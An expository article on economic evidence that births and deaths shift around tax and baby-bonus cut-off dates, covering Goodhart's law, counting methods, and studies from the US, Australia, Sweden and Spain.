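# Deaths and births shifted around tax changes as evidence that incentives can move hard outcomes

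## Goodhart's law, cut-off dates and how a shift is detected

Some taxes and payments depend on the date of a birth or a death. A family may owe much less estate tax, a tax on what a dead person leaves, if a parent dies on the first day of new rules instead of the day before. Parents may receive a lump sum only if their baby is born on or after a set date. Economists have studied several such changes, and a number of them have found that some births and deaths shift in response. In the United States, Kopczuk and Slemrod (2001), in *Dying to Save Taxes*, found some evidence of a small "death elasticity", their term for how strongly the timing of death responds to the tax at stake. In Australia, Gans and Leigh (2009), in *Born on the first of July*, studied a $3,000 "baby bonus" for children born on or after 1 July 2004. Parents appear to have timed births to collect it, even though the government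 had announced it only seven weeks ahead.

These findings often serve as evidence for the much wider claim that people will game any measure once money depends on it, even one as solid as a date of death. That claim is usually called Goodhart's law, although the British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about something narrower.

### Goodhart's footnote

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when monetarist economists such as Milton Friedman were arguing that governments should watch and control the quantity of money. That advice depends on a predictable demand for money, meaning that the amount people hold is steadily related to their incomes and to interest rates. The Bank asked Goodhart to check whether this was true in Britain. As Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?*, the results, published in 1970, showed a fairly stable relation both for narrow money (M1, roughly cash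 and current accounts) and for broad money (£M3, which also includes deposits that pay interest). The Bank preferred £M3 as its main measure. It also used the finding as one argument for lifting the direct limits on bank lending that had been in force almost continuously since 1939, because if demand for money was stable, interest rates alone should be enough to control the quantity of money.

The limits ended in 1971, and the banks began competing hard for deposits. By 1972–73 broad money was growing far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. At one point some well-placed borrowers could arguably profit by borrowing money and putting it straight back into a bank deposit, which increased £M3 without financing anything. Goodhart's equation failed within a couple of years of being estimated, while the one for M1 held up. Similar equations were failing in most developed countries,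 and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

Goodhart turned that observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. A bibliography from the host, the Reserve Bank of Australia, traces the first reference to the law to his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". In the usual wording, which Steele (1999) gives in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Steele adds that the regularities in question are real ones, not flukes, but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected. In Britain those institutions included the lending limits. Take them away and the old relation goes too, without anybody having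 to falsify a figure. (Even this founding case is open to dispute. Critics blamed loose monetary policy for the failure, where Goodhart mostly blames the change of regime.)

The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following Keith Hoskin, a writer on accountability. Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997) is about the audit of British universities, where the people being assessed know what the assessors count. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) distinguishes two ideas that the popular phrase covers. Goodhart noticed that an inference about a system breaks down when the rules change, while the social scientist Donald Campbell, who seems to have made his point earlier, was concerned with people exploiting the numbers that others use to judge them.

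For births and deaths, one version of Goodhart's law can hold while the other fails. The regularity is the steady daily pattern of births, and the measure is the date on the certificate. A baby bonus could disrupt the pattern for a fortnight while every certificate remained true. Neither version includes a number, so neither helps much in judging whether a tax change will move one death in a thousand or half of them.

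### Why a date looks safe

A hard outcome is an event that is easy to verify and seems difficult to fake or influence. Births and deaths are among the hardest outcomes. A doctor or midwife usually attends, someone outside the family certifies the event, and a public registry records it.

Self-employment income is easier to misreport than a date of birth, because no third party confirms it to the tax authority. Third parties do confirm most other kinds of income, which makes misreporting easy to catch. The same is true of a date of birth, because a hospital records it. *New Evidence on Taxes and the Timing of Birth* (LaLumia, Sallee and Turner, 2013) used US tax returns from 2001 to 2010 to compare parents whose babies arrived just before and just after New Year. Among low-income parents with self-employment income, reported incomes diverged sharply between the two groups, and each group clustered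 near the amount that would earn it the largest tax credit.

Biology also limits shifting, since doctors can hasten or delay a birth by a few days but not by a month. LaLumia and colleagues treat births at least 24 days from New Year as very unlikely to have been moved for tax reasons. An early delivery can also harm the child, a false certificate may require a professional to risk their career, and a dying person usually has little control over when they die.

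Still, the dates of births and deaths can be moved a little, and birth dates have become easier to choose. Jacobson, Kogelnik and Royer (2020), in *Holiday, Just One Day Out of Life*, report that caesarean sections, which a hospital can schedule to the hour, rose from 21% of US births in 1996 to 31.9% in 2016. Inductions, which fix the birth within one to three days, rose from 10% of single births in 1990 to over 23% in 2012. For deaths, Gans and Leigh (2006), in *The Millennium Bub*, can only suggest that patients may will themselves to live a little longer, or that patients and families may agree to continue life support. The date of birth is therefore now a scheduling decision for a good share of babies, even though whether a birth took place is still a hard fact.

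### What a cut-off date does

A cut-off date is the day on which a tax or payment changes, so that an event one day earlier or later has a different money value. The American New Year is an example that comes round annually. Child-related tax benefits are not prorated: a baby born late on 31 December brings the parents the full benefit for the year just ending, worth over $1,700 on average in LaLumia and colleagues' data, and one born an hour or two later brings nothing for that year. If the government paid the same sum in proportion to the days of the year, a single day would be worth less than $5. (The parents do give up a year of benefits at the other end, when the child ages out, but that is 17 or more years off.)

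A tax change that takes effect on a single day tempts people to shift births or deaths across that date. It also makes any response much easier to detect, because researchers know in advance which day to examine and which way events should move.

### Missing and excess events

A register doesn't show whether a particular baby's birth date was chosen, so the evidence has to come from comparing the counts with what they would have been without the cut-off.

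Births follow strong weekly and seasonal rhythms, and fewer babies arrive at weekends and on holidays, when hospitals schedule fewer deliveries. Comparing a Monday holiday with the Wednesday after it would therefore mislead. Jacobson and colleagues, who had nearly 9 million Californian births from 2000 to 2016, matched each day near a holiday with the same weekday just outside the affected period: 14 days earlier for days before the holiday, 21 days later for days after it. Gans and Leigh's millennium study took all 10,592 days from 1975 to 2003 and estimated

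$$Y_i = M_i + W_i + D_i + A_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $Y_i$ is the number of births (or deaths) on day $i$, $W_i$ is the effect of the day of the week, $D_i$ that of the day of the year, $A_i$ that of the particular year, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains. $M_i$ is the part of interest, the extra events in January 2000 that none of the other terms can explain. It came to 12% more births in the first week of the month, although the two economists knew of no policy that paid parents to wait. That is a useful warning, since a date can attract births for its own sake, and a spike on a cut-off date is not automatically about money.

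The researcher then compares the actual counts with the prediction, looking for a shortfall on one side of the cut-off and a matching excess on the other. As an invented example, suppose a payment starts on a Monday and the model predicts 3,500 births in both the week before and the week after.

| Invented example | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week before the cut-off | 3,500 | 3,000 | −500 |
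| Week after the cut-off | 3,500 | 4,000 | +500 |
| Both weeks | 7,000 | 7,000 | 0 |

Here 500 births moved, but the two weeks differ by 1,000 because each shifted birth lowers the earlier week's count by one and raises the later week's by one. A newspaper could accurately report that births rose by a third from one week to the next, although one in seven of the births expected in the earlier week moved.

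Regression estimates can also count a shifted birth twice. In the seven-day version of the millennium study, the January effect was about 80 births a day, or 560 over the week. But the estimate compares January days with December days, so each birth postponed from December to January lowers one count and raises the other. If postponement explained the whole effect, only about 280 births moved.

The bottom row of the table distinguishes a shift in timing from a change in the total. The payment in the example changed when babies were born but not how many. If the counts had been 3,500 and 4,000, there would be 500 extra births after the cut-off and no matching shortfall before it. Those births might have been shifted from more than a week before the cut-off, or the prediction might have been wrong. The payment could not have caused them through new conceptions, because it was announced only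 seven weeks ahead. With deaths, the total over a long enough period cannot change, so an unmatched excess suggests something like a flu outbreak or a window that is too small.

The width of the window matters a good deal. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that 120 of the 500 missing births are missing from the last day before the cut-off, and that 250 of the excess births fall on the first day after it. A researcher who looked only at those two days would find a net gain of 130 births and might conclude that the payment had raised the total. But a wide window makes a shift harder to detect. Over four weeks on each side, the same 500 births are under 4% of the expected count, and chance variation in each total (roughly the square root of the expected number) is about 118 births, double the 59 or so for one week. A wide window also takes in more unrelated events. In the millennium study,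 going from 7 to 28 days cut the daily effect from about 80 births to about 32, but raised the implied January–December gap over the whole window from 560 to nearly 900.

Jacobson and colleagues chose the window in which missing and excess births come closest to cancelling out, which runs from 11 days before a holiday to 16 days after. Within it, about 500 births move per holiday, or 18% of those expected on the holiday and the following day. This rule seems sensible for holidays, because they do not add births. But it assumes that the total number of births stayed the same, so it cannot be used to test that assumption.

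Small shifts are hard to detect whatever the window. If 50 births had moved in the invented example, the gap between the weeks would be 100, against chance variation of about 84 in that gap. Studies of deaths face this problem. Gans and Leigh estimate that about 50 deaths moved when Australia abolished its federal inheritance tax in 1979, according to a summary at APO, an Australian policy library. At the country's 1975–2003 average of 327 deaths a day, that would make a gap of 100 between the two weeks, with chance variation of about 68. When so few events shift, counts around a single cut-off date are weak evidence on their own.

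Counts are even less useful when the cut-off falls on a holiday every year, as the American one does. Parents and doctors may want to avoid New Year's Day with or without a tax saving, so Jacobson and colleagues leave it out of their main analysis. LaLumia and colleagues instead compared families, testing whether babies born within a week of New Year were more likely to arrive in December if their parents had more tax to save. As a placebo test, they ran the same comparison on babies born in the first week of December and the last week of January, where the tax saving should have had no effect. They still found an effect, about a third the size of the main one. Most of it came from parents adjusting their reported self-employment income, which changes the calculated tax saving. Without the placebo test, some of this reporting effect would have been mistaken for a change in birth timing.

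### Real and reporting responses

Everything so far concerns recorded dates, which can shift in two ways. A real response changes when the event happens, as when an obstetrician moves a caesarean from 29 June to 2 July. A reporting response changes only the recorded date, as when a baby is born at 11 p.m. on 30 June and somebody writes 1 July.

Daily counts cannot distinguish postponed operations from altered certificates, because both take one event from the day before the cut-off and add one to the day after. More years of data would not help. Telling them apart requires evidence that changes with the event and not with the paperwork, such as the method of delivery, the baby's weight or the hospital's own logs. In California, caesareans account for about half of the holiday dip in births, which looks like real rescheduling. But roughly a quarter of the dip is a fall in spontaneous births,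 which nobody schedules. Doctors may have induced some babies before the holiday who would otherwise have arrived on their own during it, or staff may have recorded a neighbouring day.

Deaths offer fewer clues of this sort. Kopczuk and Slemrod say they cannot rule out "ex post doctoring" of the date. They think the response is at least partly real because they find that deaths are more likely to be postponed than hastened. The strength of this evidence depends on whether a death can be falsely dated earlier as easily as later.

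## Deaths around changes in estate and inheritance taxes

### Thirteen changes to the American tax

Kopczuk and Slemrod used federal estate tax returns, which, unlike a death register, show what each person owned as well as when they died. This let them limit the study to people rich enough for the tax to matter. They examined 13 major changes to the tax after Congress created it in 1916, according to Time's *Death or Taxes*. The changes ran from March 1917 to January 1984, and eight were increases and five were cuts, according to a personal-finance blog, Consumerism Commentary's *Changes in Estate Tax Law Affect When People Die*.

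Studying both tax cuts and tax increases guards against some errors. If fewer people die in the last days of December for reasons unrelated to tax, the dip will look like postponement before a January tax cut, but it will count against the theory before a January increase, when the theory predicts more deaths in December.

Within about two weeks of a change, wealthy people were slightly more likely to die when the tax was lower. Time describes the effect as small but statistically significant. Popular accounts of the paper often say that each $10,000 of tax saved raises the chance of dying in the low-tax period by 1.6 percent. If that means 1.6 percent of an even chance, a $10,000 saving raises the probability from 50% to 50.8%. If it means 1.6 percentage points, the probability rises to 51.6%. Either way, the figure can only hold for modest savings, because at the same rate a saving of $1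 million would push the probability past 100%.

The 2001 argument that the shift is partly real, because postponement is commoner than hastening, assumes that a death is as easy to misdate in one direction as in the other. That seems doubtful. (The abstract that Kopczuk and Slemrod published in 2003 keeps the warning about doctored dates but omits this argument.)

False dates alone would produce more apparent postponements than hastenings, because it is easier to report a death late than early. If a tax cut starts on Monday and a man dies at home late on Sunday evening, his family can wait until morning to call the doctor and say that they have just found him. If a tax increase starts on Monday and he dies that evening, the family needs a doctor willing to certify a false date, and anyone who saw him alive on Monday could contradict it. Where a tax change took effect in January, any tendency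 to hold on until New Year for its own sake would produce the same asymmetry. The asymmetry is therefore compatible with a real response to the tax, but it isn't much evidence for one.

The paper won a 2001 Ig Nobel Prize, an award for achievements that "cannot or should not be reproduced", as Harding explains in *Business prof wins not so noble Nobel*. Economists in Australia and Sweden later looked for the same effect in cases where a government had abolished the tax altogether.

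### Australia's missing fifty

An Australian estate of A$1 million or more owed 27.9% in federal tax if its owner died on 30 June 1979, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Dying for Taxes*. If the owner died a day later, the estate owed nothing, which saved the heirs at least A$279,000. *Did the Death of Australian Inheritance Taxes Affect Deaths?* (Gans and Leigh, 2006) estimates that about 50 people's deaths moved past this cut-off, over half of those who would have owed the tax.

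"Over half" is a startling share, and it takes some work to reconcile with the other published figures. The Wilson Quarterly gives the proportion of taxable estates as about 9%. At Australia's long-run average of nearly 2,300 deaths a week, that would be a little over 200 people. Fifty deaths would then be only about a quarter of those liable. (The 1979 total was probably somewhat lower than the long-run average, but not by enough to close the gap.)

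Time, however, reports that only 90 people a week died owing the tax, and 50 is more than half of 90. The figure of 90 is consistent with the 9% if the 9% refers to about 1,000 estates a week that came before the tax authorities, and not to all deaths. That is plausible, because many people die owning very little. It would also explain why The Wilson Quarterly reports a 5% fall in deaths in the final week, since 50 is 5% of 1,000 but only about 2% of 2,300.

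The larger problem is that daily counts contain no information about wealth. Gans and Leigh assumed that everyone whose death moved would have owed tax. Their estimate of 50 deaths is also imprecise. Given the chance variation in weekly counts, the data are roughly compatible with anything from no shift to nearly 120 deaths, which is more than the number of people liable. The Australian counts can therefore support the claim that some deaths moved, but hardly the claim that half of the taxable deaths did.

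In the draft of *Did the Death of Australian Inheritance Taxes Affect Deaths?*, Gans and Leigh wrote that the death rate "is highly elastic" over the very short run, meaning that it responds strongly to the tax. In the published abstract, they softened "is" to "may be" and added that misreporting could explain the results.

### Sweden's two New Years

Swedish researchers can link each death to the person's wealth, which removes the main weakness of the Australian study. Sweden repealed its inheritance tax in two steps. Spouses stopped paying on 1 January 2004, and Parliament voted to exempt all other heirs starting on 1 January 2005. Until then, children paid 10% on an inheritance above 70,000 kronor, rising to 30% on the part above 670,000 (Erixson 2014, *Health Responses to a Wealth Shock*).

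In *Living to save taxes*, Eliason and Ohlsson (2008) first used simple counts and found 17% fewer deaths than expected on the day before the repeals. By Erixson's figure, about 300 people die in Sweden each day, so this is about 50 fewer deaths.

Tax can't easily explain the whole fall in deaths. Escobar (2017), in *Inheritance tax evasion*, counts 14,902 married people who died in 2003 with enough wealth for a surviving spouse to face the tax, or about 41 a day. Even if all 41 had survived past midnight on New Year's Eve 2003, deaths that day would have fallen by less than 14%. The rest of the fall must come from something else, or mostly from the second repeal, which affected many more families. New Year itself is an obvious possible cause.

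Eliason and Ohlsson (2010) compared people with and without taxable estates who died on New Year's Eve or New Year's Day, since any general reluctance to die on New Year's Eve should affect both groups alike. At New Year 2004, people whose estates were taxable for a spouse were 12 percentage points more likely than others to have died on New Year's Day. At New Year 2005, the gap was 10 points for estates taxable for other legal heirs. Eliason and Ohlsson (2013), in *Timing of death and the repeal of the Swedish inheritance tax*, again reported the 10-point gap and found signs of a shift over a longer period around the repeal.

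These percentages represent few people. About 80 married people with taxable wealth would normally die over the two days, half on each, so a gap of 12 points means about ten died on the later day instead of the earlier one. Chance alone would often shift the split in a group that size by five or six points. Escobar found no significant jump in deaths at the 2004 cut-off in a similar group, but that test could miss a shift of ten deaths.

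The comparison also depends on how researchers decide whose estates were taxable. Heirs in Sweden wrote the estate reports themselves, and before the repeal they had a reason to keep the total below the threshold. According to Escobar, 37% of inheriting spouses paid tax in 2003, while almost half of estates were above the threshold after the tax was repealed. Suppose that 100 married people die on New Year's Eve and 100 on New Year's Day, and that no death moves. If heirs report 37 taxable estates for the first day and 48 for the second, 56% of the "taxable" deaths fall on the later day, against 45% of the others. Under-reporting alone would then produce a gap of 11 points, about as large as the one Eliason and Ohlsson found. Classifying people by wealth recorded before they died would avoid the problem. Checking dates further from the cut-off would also help, because moved deaths should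 affect the comparison for only a few weeks, whereas a gap caused by under-reporting would persist for months.

The Asian tsunami of 26 December 2004 killed many Swedes, and in April 2005 Parliament waived the tax for everyone who had died between 17 and 31 December, out of concern for the bereaved families. In the end, heirs owed no tax whether the person died on New Year's Eve or New Year's Day. This doesn't undermine the two-day comparison, because nobody could have known about the waiver that week. The opposition had asked for a repeal backdated to September, but the government had refused. Deaths in the tsunami should also fall outside the two days, but they could distort a comparison over a longer period unless researchers remove them.

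The waiver may have provided a useful test of the tax explanation. In an early draft covering three tax changes, Eliason and Ohlsson (2007) found a 16% fall in deaths just before the expected reductions and no such fall before an unexpected one. The unexpected reduction appears to be the waiver, which was backdated to 17 December and had not been announced by then, so people could not have postponed their deaths to benefit from it. This gives the tax explanation some support, though an ordinary day in mid-December is an imperfect comparison for New Year's Eve.

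### How a death could move

The usual explanations for these shifts in the timing of deaths are that dying people delay death by force of will, that families and doctors make different decisions about care, or that someone records the wrong date.

The evidence that people can delay death through willpower is mixed at best. Slemrod, speaking to Harding, pointed to New York City hospitals, which reported 50% more deaths in the first week of 2000 than in the last week of 1999, but this is a raw comparison of two winter weeks in one city. The Wilson Quarterly cites a very large study of cancer patients who died between 1989 and 2000, which found no sign that they could delay death until after Thanksgiving or Christmas. Some patients may care more about their children's inheritance than about another Christmas, but if willpower could reliably delay death by a few days, a study of that size would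 probably have found some trace of it.

Decisions about care seem a more plausible mechanism, because a family can change the time of death by asking a hospital to continue life support over a weekend or by agreeing to stop it. The direct evidence is mostly anecdotal. William Zabel, a New York estate lawyer, told Time in 2010 that some clients had said they would rather end treatment that year than live into a year when their estates would be taxed. Researchers could test this explanation with hospital records. If it is right, the shift should appear among patients on life support but not among people who die in accidents.

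None of these economists reports a case of someone altering a death certificate, but the length of the shift offers some indirect evidence on whether families falsified dates. A family might conceal a death overnight, but could hardly do so for two weeks. The longer disturbance that Eliason and Ohlsson found would therefore suggest that the timing of deaths really changed, unless it results from under-reported estates. False dates should also be more common for deaths at home than in hospital, where staff record the time.

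For now the likeliest account is probably a mixture of care decisions and false dates, but the available evidence doesn't establish the proportions.

### Planning is easier than postponing

Estate planning is a much better way to reduce estate tax than timing a death. In *Bequest and Tax Planning*, Kopczuk studied how the estates reported on American tax returns varied with the length of the final illness. Reported estates were 15 to 20% smaller when the illness had lasted months or years, and about 5 to 10% smaller when it had lasted days or weeks. Medical bills and lost income do not appear to explain the difference, which Kopczuk attributes to "deathbed" estate planning.

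These percentages are not in the same units as a shift in dates, but they can be put in terms of money. At a tax rate of 55%, taking 15 to 20% off the taxable estate saves the heirs 8 to 11 cents on each dollar of it. That saving is available in any year, to anyone with a lawyer and a few months' warning. A cut-off date helps only those who happen to be close to death when it arrives, and a date allows much less room for adjustment than a valuation does. (The evidence on how people respond to estate taxes in general is still "spotty", in the words of Kopczuk (2012), in *Taxation of Intergenerational Transfers and Wealth*.)

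### The year without an estate tax

The United States seemed likely to provide a much stronger test in 2010. Republicans in Congress had tried to repeal the estate tax permanently in 2001 but could not overcome a filibuster, according to ABC News's *Lack of Estate Tax in 2010*. They settled for a gradual reduction, with full repeal in 2010 and the old tax returning in 2011. Under that schedule, the estate of someone who died on 31 December 2010 would owe no estate tax, while the estate of someone who died a day later would be taxed at rates of up to 55% on everything above $1 million.

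In January 2010 Slemrod predicted that some deaths had moved from the end of 2009 into the new year. He expected the "really morbid stuff" to come that December, according to Boing Boing's *Death, taxes and the Ig Nobel Awards* (2010). Gans told Time that a rise in deaths that January similar in size to Australia's was "plausible". Zabel guessed that 20 or 30 people might hasten their deaths during the year, and an accountant in San Francisco feared for one client in particular. These predictions don't show how many deaths actually moved.

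On 17 December 2010, Congress then changed the incentive by bringing the estate tax back for 2011 at 35%, with an exemption of $5 million (Gordon, Joulfaian and Poterba 2016, *Choosing Between an Estate Tax and a Basis Carryover Regime*). The law also let the executors of people who died in 2010 choose between the new estate tax and no estate tax. If they chose no estate tax, the heirs would owe capital gains tax on the increase in value since the dead person had bought the assets.

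The date of death no longer affected federal tax on a $4 million estate, but it still did for larger estates. For example, if an unmarried person with $10 million and no debts died on 1 January 2011, the estate tax would be $1.75 million. Under the old law, it could have been nearly $5 million. If the person died a day earlier and the heirs sold everything at once, they would owe about $465,000 in capital gains tax, at the 15% rate and after a $1.3 million allowance against the gains. This assumes that gains made up 44% of the estate, the average share that Gordon and colleagues found on the returns of estates that chose the capital gains option. Dying a day earlier would therefore still have saved the family almost $1.3 million.

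No published study appears to have measured whether deaths moved at either end of 2010. National death counts could hardly show such a shift. Time estimated that about 5,500 people with estates large enough to be taxed die in a typical year, or just over 100 a week. Even if half of one week's deaths in this group had moved across the cut-off, the national weekly count would have changed by only about 50. That count is about 48,000, and it varies by around 220 by chance alone.

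Tax returns are the natural alternative, but the rules for filing them changed on the same dates. Executors had to file for estates above $3.5 million in 2009 and above $5 million in 2010, and those who chose the capital gains option used a separate form. The number of estate tax returns would therefore have dropped at New Year 2010 even if no deaths had shifted. A researcher would need to combine both forms and keep only estates large enough to require filing in every year.

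Gordon and colleagues measured how executors chose between the estate tax and the capital gains option after a death. When the cost of the estate tax relative to the capital gains option rose by 1% of the estate's value, executors were 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points less likely to file an estate tax return.

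## Births around baby bonuses and tax deadlines

Births are much easier to move than deaths. When a payment starts on a fixed day, parents with an induction or caesarean scheduled before that day have a reason to ask for a later date.

### Seven weeks' notice

The Australian government announced its baby bonus on 11 May 2004. The A$3,000 payment was tax-free and had no income test, and parents of twins received it twice (Sakata 2010, *オーストラリアの出産給付制度*, an article on Australia's birth payments). The bonus replaced two older benefits, so families gained at most about A$2,150. Deutscher and Breunig (2016), in *Baby Bonuses*, put the median gain from a July birth at about A$1,700. About a quarter of families would have been financially better off with a June birth, but few of them seem to have brought the date forward. The tax refund they stood to lose was paid over five years and depended on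 future income, so many probably didn't know its value.

Babies due around 1 July had been conceived about seven months before the announcement, so the bonus could change when they were born but not increase the number of births.

Gans and Leigh had the number of births in Australia for every day from 1975 to 2004. About 500 babies were born on Wednesday 30 June 2004, which puts that day in the lowest 1% of weekdays over the 30 years, according to O'Shea, in *How a New Law Created Australia's Largest Birthday*. The next day there were 1,005, the most on any of the 10,958 days and over 200 more than expected. (An early press report, Martin (2006), in *Births, conceptions and deaths. Money changes everything*, gave 490 and 978. The later counts are slightly higher for both days, probably because some parents register births late.)

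After allowing for weekdays, seasons and holidays, Gans and Leigh estimated that parents had moved over 1,000 births from June to July. Gans later gave the figure as 1,167 in an article for Crikey, an Australian news site. This is about a tenth of the births expected in the last two weeks of June. Nearly a fifth of the moved births fell on 1 July, and nearly four-fifths within the first two weeks of July.

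It is less clear how far each birth moved. In their 2006 draft, Gans and Leigh wrote that about a quarter of the births that moved had done so by more than two weeks, but in the 2009 article they reduced this to more than one week. Daily counts don't follow individual babies, so researchers have to infer the distance from how long the counts stay unusual on either side of the cut-off. Deutscher and Breunig point out that hospital scheduling can lengthen this period. If postponed caesareans fill the list for 5 July, the hospital may push an unrelated caesarean to 12 July, which extends the excess into the second week even though no parents delayed a birth that long for the money. Even the 2009 figure may therefore be too high.

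Gans and Leigh call this an "introduction effect", meaning a distortion caused by announcing a policy before it starts. Once the bonus was in force, every newborn qualified, so nobody gained by delaying a birth.

### Postponed operations

Most of the shift came from inductions and caesareans. Together they made up 42% of births in the last week of June and 52% in the first week of July, according to *Baby bonus. The needless, dangerous birth boom coming soon* (Martin, 2013). The largest fall in June was in induced vaginal births, and the largest rise in July was in caesareans. Some women who would have had an induction in June may have had a caesarean in July, but totals by method are not enough to confirm this.

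The change in methods is good evidence that most of these births really happened later, since staff who only wrote down a false date would have had no particular reason to choose scheduled births. Staff could also plausibly have redated only babies born shortly before midnight. At a normal weekday rate of about 800 births, redating every baby from the last three hours of 30 June would account for only about 100. Leigh told Martin in 2006 that some falsification might have occurred, but it could explain only a small part of the total.

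Birth weights also suggest real delays. Gans and Leigh found more heavy babies after the cut-off in areas that accounted for 36% of Australian births. Deutscher and Breunig, using national data, found that average weight jumped by 30 to 60 grams at 1 July. If one in ten July babies had been delayed from June and each weighed 250 grams more as a result, the average would rise by 25 grams, which is within the margin of error of their estimates. Doctors may also have been more willing to postpone the births of healthy, larger babies, which would add to the jump. Average length of pregnancy did not rise significantly at the cut-off, though it was already climbing in late June, possibly because some mothers tried to wait for July and failed.

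### The 2006 increase and the case for smaller steps

On 1 July 2006 the bonus rose by A$834 to A$4,000. The date was a Saturday, so the largest jump in the raw counts came on Monday 3 July. Gans and Leigh estimated that parents moved 687 births from the last week of June to the first week of July. The government had announced the increase two years earlier, but conception is too unpredictable for many couples to have planned a birth for a particular week.

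Deutscher and Breunig applied the same method to an older payment, the Maternity Allowance of 1996, and compared the three changes.

| Change | Gain in 2004 Australian dollars | Share of the previous fortnight's births that moved |
|---|---|---|
| Maternity Allowance, 1 February 1996 | 1,030 | 4% |
| Baby bonus, 1 July 2004 | varied, median about 1,700 | 10% |
| Increase in the bonus, 1 July 2006 | 780 | 6% |

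Parents moved more births in 2006 than in 1996, even though they stood to gain less money. Deutscher and Breunig suggest that this is partly because caesareans grew from around 20% to around 30% of births. News coverage of the record day for births in 2004 may also have contributed, because it let parents and doctors know that others had moved births.

The next increase, from A$4,187 to A$5,000, was due in July 2008. Marginal Revolution's *Government Incentives to Overcook Babies* reported in March of that year that Gans and Leigh had asked the government to phase it in. In Crikey, Gans had proposed steps of less than A$100, at a cost of a few million dollars. The government declined, partly because of "something about the fiscal year", as Gans recalled to Martin. Sakata's monthly birth rates show another dip in June 2008.

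Phasing in seems a good remedy. With nine weekly steps of about A$90, parents who postponed a birth by a week would gain A$90 instead of A$813. If they responded in proportion to the money, just as many births might move in total, but they would be spread over nine dates and no hospital would face a record day. Fewer would probably move, since A$90 is hardly worth rearranging an operation for. Phasing in need not add to the cost, because half of the steps could come before the planned date and half after it, but some parents would then get less than the government had led them to expect.

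### Did waiting harm the babies?

In a 2007 paper on the bonus, Gans and Leigh wrote that delaying births for non-medical reasons seemed likely to have only "adverse health consequences for babies and parents". *Newsflash! Gans and Leigh*, a post on the Australian feminist blog Hoyden About Town, disputed this. It argued that doctors typically schedule routine inductions and caesareans at 38 or 39 weeks, often for convenience, so postponing one by a week brings it closer to the natural date and would be expected to increase birth weight. The Swedish study that Gans and Leigh had cited on the dangers of late birth found the best results at 39 to 41 weeks, with newborns' health scores dropping only from week 42.

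By the time their article was published, Gans and Leigh had data on infant deaths and found no increase. The blogger took this as vindication. Gans replied in the comments that nobody, including the critics, had systematic evidence on whether the delays were harmful, and that the papers were about money influencing medical decisions. Another commenter answered that money already influenced those decisions, because hospitals and obstetricians gain from scheduling births early, and that the bonus may simply have counteracted that incentive.

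The deaths are too rare to settle much. If delay had doubled a risk of two deaths per thousand, a thousand moved births would have meant two more deaths, too few to detect in a national count. But the critic's point about timing is persuasive, and the 2007 claim that delay could only do harm was too strong. Gans later came partly round to the critic's view. In 2013, when the government planned to cut the bonus from A$5,000 to A$500 the following March, he told Martin that bringing births forward would be worse than delaying them, and recalled a study in which higher birth weights might have been beneficial.

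To look for longer-term effects, Deutscher and Breunig compared the reading and numeracy scores, in the third year of school, of children born just before and just after 1 July 2004. They left out the states where that date also decides when a child starts school. They found no clear difference, but only about one child in ten was one whose birth had been shifted, so even a sizeable effect on those children would barely change the average. The children born in July were also more likely to be girls, to live outside the big cities and to come from English-speaking homes, and their parents had received the bonus.

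The other two Australian changes had mixed results. Children born just after the 2006 increase had slightly better development scores in their first year of school, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those born just after 1 February 1996 were over five percentage points less likely to receive a university offer. Delayed birth is unlikely to have caused a gap that large. Only 4% of births had moved, so even if none of those children had received an offer, the offer rate for children born in the following fortnight would have fallen by only about two points from its usual 55% or so. Deutscher and Breunig suggest that differences in family background explain the gap, but it could also be due to chance.

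### Spain's abolition brought births forward

Spain created the opposite incentive on 10 May 2010, when the government announced that it would stop paying its €2,500 baby bonus for children born after 31 December. The bonus was more than twice the median monthly earnings of employed women, so parents expecting a baby in early January had a reason to ask for a December delivery. In *The Impact of Scheduling Birth Early on Infant Health*, Borra, González and Sevilla (2016) estimate that over 2,000 families did so, at a time of year with about 9,000 births a week. On average, these babies were born one to two and a half weeks early.

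To measure the effect on health, Borra and colleagues combined the babies born on both sides of New Year and compared them with babies born on the same dates in other years. Families who move a birth may differ from those who don't, which could distort a comparison of December babies with January babies. Moving a birth doesn't change the make-up of the combined group, because the family stays in it whichever side it chooses. The researchers used babies born in October and November to allow for anything that affected the whole winter.

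They found that the moved babies weighed about 250 grams less than they would have otherwise. The share under 2,500 grams, the usual threshold for low birth weight, did not rise significantly, so doctors seem to have moved mainly full-term pregnancies. But there were over 600 extra hospital stays, mostly in the first two months of life, and stays for bronchitis in the second month rose by nearly half. The extra stays would amount to about three for every ten moved babies, which is a lot for healthy full-term births. Crowded wards could have affected other babies too, or a wave of infections may have peaked when the New Year babies were most vulnerable. Comparing the New Year babies with autumn babies would not fully remove the effect of such a wave.

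González and Maitra (2025), in *Born Too Soon?*, followed these children for longer. Family doctors diagnosed about 10% more bronchiolitis in the first year among babies born within a week of the cut-off, but the researchers found no sign of lasting respiratory illness. But in Catalonia, children born in the last 11 days of December 2010 had grades 0.08 standard deviations lower at age seven than children born on the same dates in other years. Spanish children start school according to their calendar year of birth, so a baby moved to December also starts a year earlier and is among the youngest in the class. The estimate largely excludes this disadvantage because it compares December children with other December children.

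González and Maitra calculate that 17% of late-December births had been moved. If those children account for the whole fall in grades, each lost about half a standard deviation, or roughly 16 months of progress. But the 17% appears to count each moved birth twice. Counting each once gives a share of about 9% and an implied loss of nearly a full standard deviation, which is hard to believe for children born a week or two early. In a study of twins, Figlio and colleagues (2014) found that a 10% lower birth weight went with test scores only 0.045 standard deviations lower. Early delivery may well have caused some of the fall in grades, but probably either something else also affected that group of children or chance exaggerated the estimate.

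### Why the American estimates differ

In the United States, the tax cut-off at New Year gives parents a reason every year to prefer a December birth. Dickert-Conlin and Chandra (1999) found a very large response. In their sample, raising the benefit by 10%, from $401 to $441, increased the chance that a baby born around New Year arrived in December from 51.6% to 53%. LaLumia and colleagues found that about $1,000 in extra benefit raises that chance by one percentage point. Their estimate was about 25 times smaller than the 1999 estimate when they used nearly the same statistical model.

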